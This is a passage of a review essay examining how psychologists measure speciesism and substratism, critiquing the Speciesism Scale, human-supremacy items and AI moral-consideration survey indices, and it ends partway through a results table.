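# Speciesism and substratism: how they are measured and whether the measures reflect moral reasoning

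## What speciesism and substratism are, and what a measure of them must isolate

Speciesism is giving a being different moral weight because of its species. Substratism is giving a being different moral weight because of the material its mind runs on, which in practice means favoring minds of living tissue over minds on computer hardware. Both concepts concern moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. Philosophers developed the two concepts in arguments over how people ought to treat animals and, later, artificial minds. Psychologists have since tried to measure how far people hold these attitudes, using questionnaires, imaginary rescues and questions about how many animals it would take to outweigh one human.

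Suppose a horse and a woman have equally painful injuries, and a passer-by has one dose of painkiller that would work equally well on either. If he gives it to the woman only because she is human, he is a speciesist in the ordinary sense. Now suppose the woman's counterpart is a digital mind, an artificial system with mental faculties, that feels the same pain as she does. If the passer-by relieves the woman's pain only because her brain is biological, he is a substratist, because he chooses by what a mind is made of instead of by species.

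These cases are hard to set up in practice. The passer-by may not believe that the horse hurts as much as the woman, and he may well not believe it of the computer, whatever the story stipulates. Or he may think that people owe each other help that they don't owe to horses. In each case the woman gets the dose, so an onlooker who sees only that learns little about why.

### Ryder, Singer and equal consideration

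Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist at an Oxford hospital, coined "speciesism" in 1970 and used it as the heading of a leaflet. He repeats the leaflet's main question in *Speciesism* (Ryder, 2020): if scientists since Darwin have found no essential biological difference between humans and other animals, why do we make an almost total moral one? In the leaflet, he also asked readers to imagine a gorilla mating with a professor of biology, and to decide whether the offspring belonged in a cage or a cradle. Peter Singer, then a philosopher at Oxford, saw the leaflet, contacted Ryder, and made the word famous with his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*.

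In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1974) starts from the fact that human beings are not equal in any measurable respect, since they differ in intelligence, strength, moral capacity and sensitivity to pleasure and pain. Anyone who bases human equality on equal abilities therefore has no answer to a society that ranks its members by IQ. Singer concludes that equality is a prescription about how to treat people. It requires equal consideration of interests, which means that like interests count alike, whoever has them. He argues that if greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, it is hard to see how it could entitle humans to use animals. The only requirement for equal consideration is sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences. Unlike a stone, a mouse has an interest in not being tormented, because it would suffer.

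Equal consideration is compatible with very unequal treatment. A pig cannot vote, so it makes no sense to demand the vote for it. In later work that Hopster quotes, Singer holds that equal pains are equally bad in any creature, but that how great a loss death is depends partly on how aware the creature was of its own existence over time. So someone who rescues a human from a burning house before a dog may be following Singer's principle. The example of the horse and the woman is clearer than the fire because it is designed so that their interests are alike.

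Singer has worded his definition of speciesism differently over the years, and the differences matter for questionnaire design. In the 1974 essay, the speciesist lets the interests of his own species override the *greater* interests of others. The 1975 book defines speciesism more broadly, as a "prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species. Singer (2023), in *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe*, a Polish translation of an extract from *Animal Liberation Now*, adds that the bias must rest solely on species membership. He also recognises a secondary form, in which people give more weight to the interests of dogs, for example, than to the similar interests of pigs.

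Ryder and Singer used "speciesism" to mean something wrong by definition. Ryder (2001), in *Why I ... believe the tide is turning against speciesism*, calls it an "irrational prejudice", and the philosopher Oscar Horta holds that discrimination in general involves some lack of justification. If the word is used this way, a researcher can't call anyone a speciesist without first settling whether the treatment was justified, which a survey cannot do. Psychologists therefore mostly use the word descriptively. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, count people as speciesist if they assign moral worth by species, whether or not they are right to do so. People can accept that description of themselves and still reject the accusation, as the philosophers Bernard Williams and Shelly Kagan have done in defending versions of the attitude.

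The two uses still tend to get confused. In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, a summary for general readers, Caviola calls the research purely descriptive and the moral question a separate one, then suggests that a psychological connection with racism might make people wonder whether speciesism is wrong too. But two attitudes can tend to occur in the same people without being wrong for the same reason, or without both being wrong.

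### The same idea about substrate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was applying the argument to artificial minds by the turn of the century. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Bostrom, 2001) lists first the principle that it makes no moral difference whether someone runs on silicon or biological tissue, provided the material does not affect functionality or consciousness. Bostrom calls the opposite view "carbon-chauvinism" and objects to it on the same grounds as he does to racism.

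Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, turned this into a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, under which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in the substrate that implements them. A being has moral status if it counts in its own right. A rock has none, so anyone may crush it without concern for the rock itself.

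This principle is conditional, and it does not imply that a computer could be conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that substrate can matter a great deal where it makes a difference to sentience or functionality. In the same chapter they report wide agreement that the AI systems of their day had no moral status. Someone can therefore accept the principle and delete such programs without contradicting it. Somebody who tells a pollster that chatbots don't matter may be a substratist, or may simply think that chatbots aren't conscious.

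The principle is also narrower than Singer's, because it covers only beings that match in everything except material, whereas Singer needs only the particular interests to match. If a digital mind feels the same pain as a person but can do far less, substrate non-discrimination does not apply, since the functionality differs. Singer's principle of equal consideration still applies, because he extends it to any being that suffers, "no matter what the nature of the being". A researcher who describes such a mind to participants can test whether they count its pain equally, but not whether they give it equal status.

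A measure of substratism must also separate substrate from origin, because digital minds differ from people in both. Bostrom and Yudkowsky pair their principle about substrate with one about ontogeny, the way a being came into existence. They argue that deliberate design does not by itself lower a being's moral status. A participant who ranks a digital mind lower because a company built it to order is reacting to its origin, which may be a bias but isn't substratism. That participant would presumably react the same way to a designed mind grown from living cells.

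### Three reasons for putting the human first

Moral anthropocentrism means giving humans moral priority over other beings, for any reason. People may do so for at least three reasons.

Singer and Bostrom object to treating group membership as a reason to count a being for less, so that it counts for less because it is a horse or runs on silicon, even if everything else about it were the same.

A belief about the being's mind is a different sort of reason, because it rests on a standard that a person could apply to every being. Caviola and colleagues list several such beliefs put forward by critics of the speciesism concept, namely that animals are less intelligent, that they are less sentient, or that they cannot be moral agents who reciprocate and bear responsibility. A person who reasons this way may be badly wrong about animals' minds, and may even have persuaded herself because she likes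 the taste of meat, but she could still apply the same standard to all beings.

People can also feel a special tie to their own species, as a father does to his own child. A father who pulls his child out of a pond before a stranger's can still think the two children are worth the same. He thinks each father has a reason to save his own child first. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) ask in *Humans first* whether people's moral anthropocentrism comes from perceived differences in mental capacity or from favouring fellow humans as such. They also distinguish two forms of this favouring: species-relativism, the view that members of every species should put their own species first, and species-absolutism, the view that humans are worth more, whoever is choosing. *Humans first* reports that many participants gave relativist judgements and that some also showed the absolutist tendency.

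In the strict sense, only the membership reason is speciesism or substratism, but some define speciesism more broadly. *Humans first* treats species-relativism as part of speciesism. Horta describes a vegan who harms no animals but donates only to humans, believing that we should always help our own species first, and calls this view speciesist. Whether or not a tie to one's own species counts as speciesism, a measure needs to separate it from the membership reason, because a relativist, unlike an absolutist, does not claim that the woman matters more than the horse from a neutral standpoint.

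People with different reasons for treating the woman first can make the same choices. Suppose the priority a person gives to relieving a being's pain is the moral weight she gives each unit of pain, times the amount of pain she thinks the being feels. Ann counts all pain alike but thinks the horse feels half as much as the woman, so the horse gets 1 × 0.5. Ben thinks the pains are equal but gives the horse's half the weight, so the horse gets 0.5 × 1. Carla thinks the pains are equal and equally important, but gives her own kind double priority because it is her own kind. Only Ben is a speciesist in the strict sense, but all three would treat the woman first and would be indifferent between relieving one woman and relieving two horses, so even a question about numbers cannot tell them apart.

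To distinguish Ann from Ben, a researcher has to either tell participants that the two beings have the same capacities and check that they accept this, or ask what they think the horse feels and adjust for their answers. To distinguish Ben from Carla, the researcher can change who is choosing by asking what a horse or a visiting alien ought to do. Ben will want the alien to save the human, but Carla has no reason to want that.

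Caviola and colleagues rely on everyday cases in which people favor one individual over another that is at least as mentally capable. They say that people treat pigs far worse than dogs, although pigs are at least as clever. They also suggest that most people would value a human with very severe mental disabilities above a chimpanzee they knew to be more capable. Loyalty to one's own species cannot explain the preference for dogs over pigs, though loyalty to dogs as members of the household might. The chimpanzee comparison is better at ruling out intelligence as an explanation, but it does not rule out loyalty to humans.

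People's beliefs about an entity's mind probably affect their survey answers much more when the entity is a digital mind than when it is an animal. Few people doubt that a horse can feel pain, but many may doubt that any computer can. A sentence in a survey telling them to assume it can is unlikely to overcome that doubt.

### Items, factors, reliability and validity

Researchers usually measure an attitude with a scale, a set of statements called items. Participants respond to each item, and the researchers average the responses into one score. For example, Caviola and colleagues wrote the item "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

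A factor is a pattern in which people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with certain others. The researcher infers that a single underlying attitude explains these answers, and names it. An item's loading measures how closely it follows the factor, with 0 meaning no relation and values near 1 meaning a very close one. Caviola and colleagues put 27 statements to 1,108 Americans online and settled on two factors. The first concerned the moral standing and use of animals, and they took it to be speciesism. They called the second ethical vegetarianism, and it included items such as "It is morally wrong to eat fish".

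The speciesism factor also included statements that are not moral. "A pig has a lower capacity to suffer than a human baby", which is a belief about minds, had a loading of .598. That is not far below the .638 of the item about animals always counting for less, which is a judgement of worth. Factor analysis groups items that the same people tend to agree with, and people who think that pigs feel little also tend to think that pigs count for little. Caviola and colleagues left the pig item out of the final scale because it carried an empirical assumption. They had to judge this from the item's meaning, since the loadings don't show whether a statement is empirical or moral.

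A reliable scale gives consistent results. It has test–retest reliability if people who score high today score high again in a month, and internal consistency if its items correlate with one another. Internal consistency is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. For items with similar spread, alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*), where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. The final six-item scale of Caviola and colleagues had an alpha of .81, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly .42. Twelve items with the same average correlation would reach about .90, so adding items can raise alpha even if they are no more closely related. Six questions about shoe size would also have a high alpha, so a high alpha is not evidence of what the items have in common.

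Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the attitude it is meant to measure. No single number captures it, so researchers build a case by checking whether the items appear to measure the attitude, whether scores correlate with what they should, and whether scores can be distinguished from those for related attitudes. For speciesism, these are beliefs about animal minds, loyalty to humans, and approval of using animals. Forced-choice dilemmas, scenarios in which the participant must favour one being or group over another with no neutral answer, also need construct validity. A dilemma has no factors or alpha, but the choice a participant makes can still misrepresent their attitude, as a score can.

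In *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, Piazza (2026) argues that psychologists have come to use "speciesism" for general support for animal exploitation. He thinks it should mean what Singer meant, which is treating a horse's pain as less important than an equal amount of a person's pain. Part of his concern is that if a speciesism score consists largely of approval for exploiting animals, researchers cannot use it to find out how much of that exploitation speciesism causes.

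### What makes a moral view a considered one

A measure that passed all of these tests would show that a person gives weight to species, but not that she has thought about it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls used the phrase "considered judgments" for judgements made in conditions favourable to judging well. He excluded those made in fright or with little confidence, and those made by people who stand to gain from the answer. A person starts with her considered judgements and looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle clashes with a judgement, she gives up or amends whichever she trusts less, and she continues until the principles and judgements fit. Rawls called that state reflective equilibrium. In its wider form, she must also consider rival moral theories and the relevant facts. A considered moral view, then, is one that a person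 still holds after weighing reasons, facts and consistency with her other judgements.

Someone might favour the woman over the horse and also believe that cleverness gives no human a claim over another. Singer's argument makes it harder to hold both views. The person might decide that the horse's pain counts equally after all, keep the preference and attribute it to a bond among humans, or accept that being human matters in itself. Reflection could lead to any of these conclusions, so a speciesist view can be a considered one. But reflection doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is right. Singer remarks that a latent prejudice is difficult to notice until somebody points it out forcefully, so a person could reflect for years without noticing one.

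Stability over time is weak evidence of reflection, because habits are stable too. Consistency between answers is better evidence, but an average score can hide inconsistency. Caviola and colleagues observe that people may agree that species membership is not a morally relevant criterion and yet disagree that animals should not be hunted for sport. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more speciesist, someone who held both opinions as strongly as possible would score 1 and 7, averaging 4. Someone who had thought the matter through and chosen the midpoint on both items would also average 4.

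## Agreement scales for speciesism

Until 2018, psychologists who wanted to measure speciesism had two established questionnaires, the Animal Attitude Scale of 1991 and the Animal Rights Scale of 2002. Caviola and colleagues thought both were unsuitable because they covered attitudes to animals in general and some of their items mixed a moral question with a factual one. For instance, the Animal Rights Scale contains the statement "Most cosmetics research done on animals is unnecessary and invalid". Someone who thinks the research is scientifically sound but morally abhorrent cannot answer this accurately. They therefore wrote their own Speciesism Scale, which is now the most widely used measure of speciesism, with more than 625 citations by Piazza's count.

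### From 27 statements to six

Caviola and colleagues wanted a mixture of abstract statements about moral worth and concrete ones about particular practices. The abstract statements are closer to the philosophical definition, but the concrete ones can expose inconsistent or self-serving views and are easier for people who aren't philosophers. However, answers to concrete statements also depend on factual beliefs. Whether circuses are acceptable depends partly on how much circus animals suffer, and two people with the same values may answer differently because they have seen very different circuses. Caviola and colleagues accepted some of this to keep the scale usable.

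They also tried to avoid items that divide people by moral theory. Consequentialists hold that only an action's results make it right or wrong, and deontologists hold that some acts are forbidden whatever the results. Either can reject speciesism. Suppose that testing a drug on animals will save many lives. If both give animals' interests the same weight as humans', the consequentialist may approve of the test and the deontologist may oppose it, and each would judge the same way if the subjects were human. An item that asked only about animal testing would give the consequentialist a higher speciesism score, although neither favors humans over animals.

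The final scale avoids this problem with an item about medical experiments that we would not perform on any human. Both people can object to that double standard. But a consequentialist might think an experiment is worse for people than for mice because people would dread it for weeks beforehand. She could then accept experiments on mice that she rejects on people, without giving the interests of mice less weight.

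Caviola and colleagues adapted some of the draft items from the two older questionnaires and wrote others. They sent the items to experts, including Singer, Horta and the legal scholar Steven Wise, and kept 27 after the feedback. In the ratings from the 1,108 Americans, the first factor explained 34% of the variation and the second 9%. Caviola and colleagues dropped three more factors because each explained only about 4 or 5%.

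The second factor, ethical vegetarianism, consisted of five items about eating, farming and hunting animals for food. It correlated with the speciesism factor at −.35, so people who gave more speciesist answers were only somewhat less inclined to think it wrong to eat animals. Caviola and colleagues connect this with the "meat paradox", the observation that most people don't want to hurt animals but eat them anyway. They suggest that people reject speciesism in the abstract, or when doing so requires no sacrifice, but make an exception for eating meat. Part of the split may be statistical, since few people are vegetarians (6% in one of the later samples) and statements that most people reject tend to form a factor of their own. Caviola and colleagues left the vegetarianism items out of the final scale, which therefore has no item about food, even though they had listed food among the core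 topics that a speciesism scale must cover.

Caviola and colleagues picked ten items from the first factor, preferring those with high loadings and no factual assumptions. They then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a single underlying attitude can account for the correlations among the items. One measure of fit is the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, and they required at least .93. The ten items reached only .88 because four pairs had something in common besides speciesism. One pair was about entertainment (circuses and sport hunting), one was about research, one was about animal rights, and one consisted of very abstract statements. After they removed one item from each pair, the remaining six reached .98. The same six reached .99 in a new sample of 187 Americans.

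| Item, paraphrased | Loading among the 27 |
|---|---|
| 1. Animals always count for less than humans | .638 |
| 2. Humans may use animals however they want | .742 |
| 3. Keeping animals in circuses to entertain people is acceptable | .701 |
| 4. Trading animals like possessions is acceptable | .545 |
| 5. Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, such as a right to life (reversed) | −.527 |
| 6. Medical experiments that we would perform on no human are acceptable on animals | .597 |

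The selection left out two statements that are closer to the philosophical definition of speciesism than any item in the scale. One was that some beings matter more than others "just because they belong to a certain species". It was among the ten, but Caviola and colleagues considered it redundant beside "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", which gives no reason. Yet Ann, who counts all pain alike but thinks a horse feels half as much as a woman, might agree that animals count for less and deny that this is because of their species. The other statement, that reducing suffering is equally important in animals and in humans, is nearly Singer's principle. It was not among the ten, although its loading of −.577 was larger in absolute value than those of items 4 and 5, which were.

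*Speciesism Scale*, the sheet Caviola, Everett and Faber provide for other researchers, marks the chimpanzee item as reversed. Researchers subtract the answer to that item from 8, because the scale has seven points, so that a higher number always means a more speciesist answer. They then average all six items. The first sample had a mean of 3.64, a little below the neutral midpoint, and a standard deviation of 1.25. Because only one item is reversed, the scale does little to correct for people who agree with every statement in a survey. Someone who answered 6 to every item without reading would score 5.33 and look strongly speciesist.

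### Do the scores last, and do they predict anything?

To check the scale's stability, Caviola and colleagues gave it to 677 Americans, along with filler questions to draw attention away from it, and invited them all back four weeks later without advance notice. The 333 who returned had scores that correlated with their earlier ones at .88. This is about as high as the correlation could be, because alpha was close to .9 on both occasions, and that much random error would limit it to roughly .90 even if nobody's attitude had changed. However, a retest correlation only reflects how people rank relative to one another, so it would have been just as high if everyone had become a point less speciesist.

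In the donation study, 140 Americans each divided 100 points between the two charities in each of three pairs. Participants read that $10 to either charity would, on average, keep one individual from pain and suffering for a day. Only the beneficiaries differed. The experimenters then donated $100 in proportion to the answers. On average, participants gave 68 points to humans and 32 to animals, 72 to humans with severe mental disabilities and 28 to chimpanzees, and 69 to dogs and 31 to pigs.

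People with higher speciesism scores gave more to the favoured group in all three pairs. This held after Caviola and colleagues adjusted for demographics, social dominance orientation (a general liking for hierarchy between groups), empathy and similar traits, and participants' ratings of how intelligent the beneficiaries were and how much pain and fear they could feel. Beyond these factors, the Speciesism Scale explained a further 17% of the variation in donations between humans and animals, and a further 7% for each of the other two pairs.

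This is the best evidence that the scale measures more than opinions about practices such as circuses. The price and duration of the relief were equal, which comes fairly close to what Singer means by like interests, and none of the six items mentions dogs, pigs or disabled people. In the chimpanzee pair, participants rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent than the disabled humans (67 against 54 out of 100) and about equally able to suffer. Low opinions of chimpanzees' minds therefore can't explain why the humans got most of the money, though loyalty to humans could.

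The adjustment for beliefs is rough, however. Participants with higher scores also thought that animals suffer less, and Caviola and colleagues grant that people's intuitive perceptions of animals may drive their choices even when they give more accurate answers in what looks like a biology quiz. The adjustment also didn't include the Animal Attitude Scale, so that older questionnaire might have predicted the donations equally well. Because Caviola and colleagues analyzed the total score, its predictive power could have come mainly from the item about moral worth or mainly from the other items.

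Their last study took place at a British university. After filling in the scale on paper, 99 students did a task that seemed unrelated, in which they opened one of two sealed envelopes of campaign material and wrote feedback for the charity. One envelope was from the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for chimpanzees, and the other was on behalf of homeless shelters. The 33 students who chose the chimpanzees had a mean score of 2.73, against 3.31 for the 66 who chose the shelters. With the other measures held constant, the regression gives an odds ratio of 3.43. If the odds of choosing the shelters start at two to one, as they were in the whole group, one extra point on the scale would raise the chance from 67% to 87%. (The article's text describes the effect as a 195% increase, which would be an odds ratio of 2.95, so one of the two figures is presumably a slip.)

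I would be more impressed by this result if item 5 were not about legal rights for chimpanzees.

The scale and the task partly overlap in content, because a student who has just agreed that chimpanzees should have such rights then chooses whether to help a campaign for those rights. Caviola and colleagues also point out that students may have guessed the study's purpose and tried to be consistent with their earlier answers.

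At the end of the study, each student could take a snack. The 26 who took beef jerky or pork crackling had a mean speciesism score of 3.47, and the 72 who took peanuts or rice crackers had a mean of 2.98. With the other measures in the model, the result was not significant at the conventional level (*p* = .07), but the article's abstract lists food choice among the behaviours the scale predicts beyond related measures. Caviola and colleagues did not record who was vegetarian, and they call this part exploratory.

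### Ranking animals lower and approving of their use

Piazza objects that five of the six items are about approval of exploiting animals, in general or in particular cases. Only the first resembles a judgement about equality, since the word "always" in it presumably covers cases where the interests are the same. Two invented respondents show how this affects the scores. The figures are their item scores after reversal.

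| Item | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Animals always count for less | 7 | 2 |
| 2. Use animals however we want | 1 | 4 |
| 3. Circuses | 1 | 5 |
| 4. Trade | 2 | 5 |
| 5. Chimpanzee rights (reversed) | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Medical experiments | 3 | 5 |
| **Mean** | **2.67** | **4.00** |

B gets a more speciesist score than A, even though A is certain that animals always count for less than humans and B disagrees. In the first American sample, A would have scored lower than nearly four-fifths of the participants, and B higher than about three-fifths. The answer to the first item has little effect on this result, because moving from one end of its scale to the other changes the mean by only one point.

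A's answers are consistent. Suppose A gives an animal's suffering a tenth of the weight of a person's, and a circus causes its animals 100 units of suffering to give its audience 5 units of pleasure. The suffering counts for 10, twice as much as the pleasure, so A condemns the circus. A is a speciesist by Singer's definition, but the scale barely detects it.

B is harder to interpret. Perhaps B believes that circus animals live well and that medical experiments prevent far more suffering than they cause, in which case B may be giving animals equal weight and getting some facts wrong. Or B may say that animals count equally because it sounds decent, but abandon the idea when it would mean closing circuses. Caviola and colleagues included concrete items to identify the second kind of person, but the first kind gets the same score.

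Piazza's count is slightly harsh. The item on medical experiments contrasts what we do to animals with what we would do to humans, so it is partly about equality too. Anyone who agrees that humans may use animals however they want can hardly give animals' interests much weight. Disagreement is less informative, since a person can reject unlimited use and still discount animals' interests heavily. The exploitation items are therefore better at identifying extreme speciesists than at separating moderate ones from people who accept equal consideration.

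How many real people resemble A or B is a separate question. The six items had an average correlation of about .42, so any two typically shared less than a fifth of their variation. People who rank animals low tend to approve of using them, but with a correlation of this size there could be many exceptions.

*Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism: Conceptual and Methodological Considerations* (Schenk, Agranov and colleagues, 2026), the comment to which Piazza was replying, describes both kinds of exception. Some people express concern for animals but take part in practices that harm them, while others give humans higher moral worth but oppose those practices. Schenk and colleagues warn of a "jingle fallacy", in which researchers treat different attitudes as one because they share a name. Studies of speciesism also differ in which animals they cover and whether they compare humans with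 animals or animals with each other.

*What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals*, a Spanish study, describes the Speciesism Scale as covering the belief that certain animals are more valuable than others, but none of the scale's six items compares one kind of animal with another. The original 27 items included a statement that people should look after pigs just as they do dogs, but it had a loading of only −.373 and was dropped. The scale did predict donations to dogs over pigs, so it is somewhat related to such preferences, but asking about dogs directly would be a better way to find out whether someone favours them.

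Schenk and colleagues want a broader instrument that covers many species and measures moral worth and harmful treatment separately. Piazza, who wants to keep Singer's meaning, thinks this gives in to "concept creep". If the broader instrument yields separate scores, the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. A would score high on moral ranking and low on approval of exploitation, B would score the reverse, and researchers could study how the two are connected. The two sides would still disagree about which score should be called speciesism. If the instrument produced only a total, the present problem would remain despite the additional items.

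Schenk and colleagues also suggest replacing concrete items with principles such as "It is morally wrong to let animals suffer for human gain". Answers then no longer depend on beliefs about what happens in laboratories. But they again depend on the respondent's moral theory, because a consequentialist who would let either animals or humans suffer for a large enough gain has to disagree with the principle. The principle also doesn't compare animals with humans, so A could agree with it wholeheartedly.

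### Overlap with the Animal Attitude Scale

If the Speciesism Scale mostly measures approval of using animals, its scores should be hard to tell apart from scores on a questionnaire designed to measure that approval, such as the Animal Attitude Scale. Piazza cites a Spanish adaptation by Suárez-Yera and colleagues (2021) that correlated so highly with the Animal Attitude Scale that the two could not be distinguished. In a student thesis on the same adaptation, *Conceptualización y Medida del Especismo en el Contexto Español*, Suárez Yera (2020) gave both questionnaires to 215 people and found high correlations between them. She also found that the Spanish Speciesism Scale was reliable and kept its single factor, which indicates that the six items vary together in Spanish too but doesn't show what they have in common.

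The items' content makes some overlap between the two scales likely. *Man's best friends* quotes one item of the Animal Attitude Scale as "It is morally wrong to hunt animals just for sport". Caviola and colleagues adapted some of their 27 draft items from that questionnaire, and one of the 27 said nearly the opposite, that hunting animals for sport is acceptable. They later removed it because it overlapped with the circus item, which they kept.

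Whether a correlation is too high for two questionnaires to be measuring different attitudes depends on their reliability. If both have reliabilities of about .8, random error limits their correlation to about .8 even when they measure exactly the same attitude. A correlation near that limit would mean that the Speciesism Scale measures almost nothing that the other questionnaire doesn't.

*Reactions against farm animal abuse*, however, suggests that the Animal Attitude Scale and the Speciesism Scale may measure different things. Its 457 participants answered both questionnaires and read scenarios in which someone mistreats farm animals. Their disapproval and willingness to step in were more closely related to their scores on the Animal Attitude Scale than on the Speciesism Scale. If the two were interchangeable, we would expect them to predict these reactions about equally well. But a more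 reliable questionnaire predicts better even when both measure the same thing, so this is only modest support for a difference.

The correlation could also be high because the scale measures speciesism well and speciesism is the main reason people approve of using animals. To test whether it is the main reason, researchers need a measure of moral ranking that has no items about using animals.

### Scales that ask about rank or priority

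The Human Supremacy Beliefs Scale has six items. Three are the claims that an animal's life is not equal in value to a human's, that animals are inferior, and that there is nothing unusual about human domination of other species. The other three favour more equality between humans and animals, and agreeing with them lowers the score, so someone who agrees with all six items scores in the middle of the scale. Dhont and Hodson (2014), in *Why do right-wing adherents engage in more animal exploitation and meat consumption?*, gave the scale to two groups of Belgian adults, of 260 and 489 people, together with eight items on animal exploitation from the Animal Attitude Scale.

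Supremacy beliefs correlated with approval of exploitation at .54 in the first group and .58 in the second. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises these correlations to about .67 and .71, so each attitude accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. One would expect such a strong correlation if ranking animals low makes people more willing to use them. But it is also far enough from 1 to suggest that there are a reasonable number of people like A and B.

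Because they had measured the two separately, Dhont and Hodson could ask why people who like hierarchy between human groups also accept the exploitation of animals. They found that belief in human supremacy accounted for part of the connection in both groups. This is the kind of question that Piazza wants speciesism scales to be able to answer. Each group answered only one survey, however, so the influence may run in the opposite direction, with people who are used to exploiting animals coming to believe that animals are inferior. (Dhont and Hodson have since reviewed the wider field in *Speciesism and the psychology of animal exploitation*, published in 2026.)

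Piazza recommends the supremacy scale for its attention to equality and singles out the item about the value of lives. That item is an odd choice for someone who wants to return to Singer, because Singer thinks death can be a greater loss for a more self-aware being. He could therefore agree that an animal's life is usually worth less than a human's without being speciesist by his own standard. The item "Animals are inferior to humans" is similarly ambiguous, because a participant may take it to be about intelligence.

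Items about priority avoid some of this. *Classic Psychedelics and Human–Animal Relations* used a five-item speciesism measure with an alpha of .87. One item, which Piazza also recommends, is "When human interests conflict with animal interests, human interests should always be given priority". This item fits Singer's 1974 definition well, since "always" includes cases where a trivial human interest conflicts with a vital animal one. Another item, which is reverse-scored, is "The suffering of animals is just as important as the suffering of humans". A would disagree with that statement and B would agree, so the item correctly scores A as more speciesist than B.

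But such items still do not separate all the reasons for putting humans first. The same measure includes the statement that we should relieve human suffering before animal suffering. Ben could agree because he gives animals' pain less weight, Carla out of loyalty to her own kind, and Ann because she thinks that humans suffer more. The item about equally important suffering distinguishes Carla better, provided that she reads it as a question about what matters from a neutral standpoint. It is less useful for distinguishing Ann, because it doesn't specify that the animal and the human are suffering equally.

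*Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* describes a Turkish instrument, the Ambivalent Speciesism Scale, which has 15 items. Five concern human superiority, two concern using animal names as insults, and eight concern what its developers, Altınal and Tekdemir, call protective speciesism. One of these eight is about supporting small farms that treat their animals better, rather than the meat industry. A person could think that animals' interests count equally and still support such farms as the lesser evil. The whole scale correlated at .57 with an established speciesism scale, so the two shared only about a third of their variation.

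To measure preferences among animals, Piazza proposes an item on whether it is worse for fishing companies to kill whales than sharks. It has the same weakness as the questions about pigs and dogs. Someone could agree because they think whales are more intelligent, feel more, or are closer to extinction, without caring about species as such.

A more promising method is to ask the same question about one species at a time. In *Some animals are more equal than others*, Bradley, Mennie and colleagues (2020) gave 483 people, most of them British, the Animal Purpose Questionnaire, which measures attitudes to using different species for different purposes. In the version that *Man's best friends* describes, participants rate how far they agree with killing each species for medical research, basic science, food, pest control and other purposes. Overall scores correlated highly with the Animal Attitude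 Scale, as one would expect, but the differences between one person's answers are more useful for measuring speciesism than the total. If someone accepts medical research on pigs but rejects it on dogs, their general opinion of medical research cannot explain the difference. Their beliefs about the two animals' minds still might, so the researcher would need to ask about those too.

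## Survey questions about substratism and concern for artificial minds

Surveys of substratism borrow heavily from the Speciesism Scale. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, gave 283 Americans a six-item measure that Ladak and colleagues had written for an earlier manuscript. The item they quote, "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", is the first item of the Speciesism Scale with "artificial beings" in place of "animals". As in the Speciesism Scale, respondents rate each item from one to seven, one item is reverse-scored, and the six ratings are averaged. Cronbach's alpha was .89, which corresponds to an average correlation between items of about .57, compared with .42 for the Speciesism Scale.

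Pauketat and Anthis define substratism as prejudice against AIs because they are made of silicon instead of carbon. But the item doesn't mention silicon or give any reason. Participants had read that artificial beings are intelligent entities built by humans, such as robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains. A participant could agree that such beings count for less because of their material, because people designed them, or because she doubts that they feel anything. The item about animals gives no reason either, but there are more possible reasons when the being is artificial.

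Comparing artificial beings only with humans also makes it hard to tell substratism from a preference for humans. Suppose Dora puts humans ahead of everyone else, including chimpanzees and any intelligent aliens. She will agree strongly with the item and look like a substratist, although she doesn't care what anyone is made of. An item that compared an artificial being with a dog, or with a flesh-and-blood alien, would help distinguish her from a real substratist.

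### What a two-item index can support

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) cut the measure down to two items for the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, a national survey of 1,232 American adults. They kept the item about counting for less, and the other item was "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to". They averaged the two answers into an index called substratism. Piazza's complaint about the Speciesism Scale also applies here, since one item is about moral rank and the other is about use.

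If the two items correlate at .57, like the average pair in the longer measure, their alpha is only about .73. With that much random error, a true correlation of .50 between substratism and a perfectly measured trait would appear as .43. This is tolerable in a large survey because the average score of a thousand people can still be quite precise, so the index can show that one group agrees more than another or that agreement is falling over time.

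Two items are too few to test whether the answers reflect a single attitude. They yield only one correlation, which a single underlying factor can always reproduce. With six items, a researcher can check whether one factor accounts for all fifteen correlations. Neither of the two items is reverse-worded to detect people who agree with everything.

Individual scores are even harder to interpret. Many people presumably think that a robot with feelings would count for less than a person, but that its owner still couldn't do whatever he liked to it. People who hold both views can get the same middling score as people who pick the midpoint on both questions.

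Even a clear trend in the average could be misleading. If Americans came to believe that AI systems feel more than they used to, fewer would say that artificial beings always count for less. The index would fall and prejudice would seem to be fading, although nobody had changed their mind about whether what a being is made of matters morally.

### Substratism as a predictor

Pauketat and Anthis measured sixteen traits and attitudes to find out what kind of person gives AI moral consideration. They used these to predict nine outcomes, including support for AI rights and beliefs about AI minds. The strongest predictors were substratism, being a science-fiction fan, feeling positive emotions towards AI, and techno-animism, the belief that technological objects can have something like a spirit.

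The table gives results for three outcomes that Pauketat and Anthis chose to represent the rest. A standardised coefficient is how many standard deviations the outcome changes when substratism rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay fixed.

| Outcome | What participants judged | Coefficient for substratism |
|---|---|---|
| Moral exclusion of AI | Whether, for example, considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings | .48 |
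| Future mind perception | How far future AIs will think and have feelings | −.30 |
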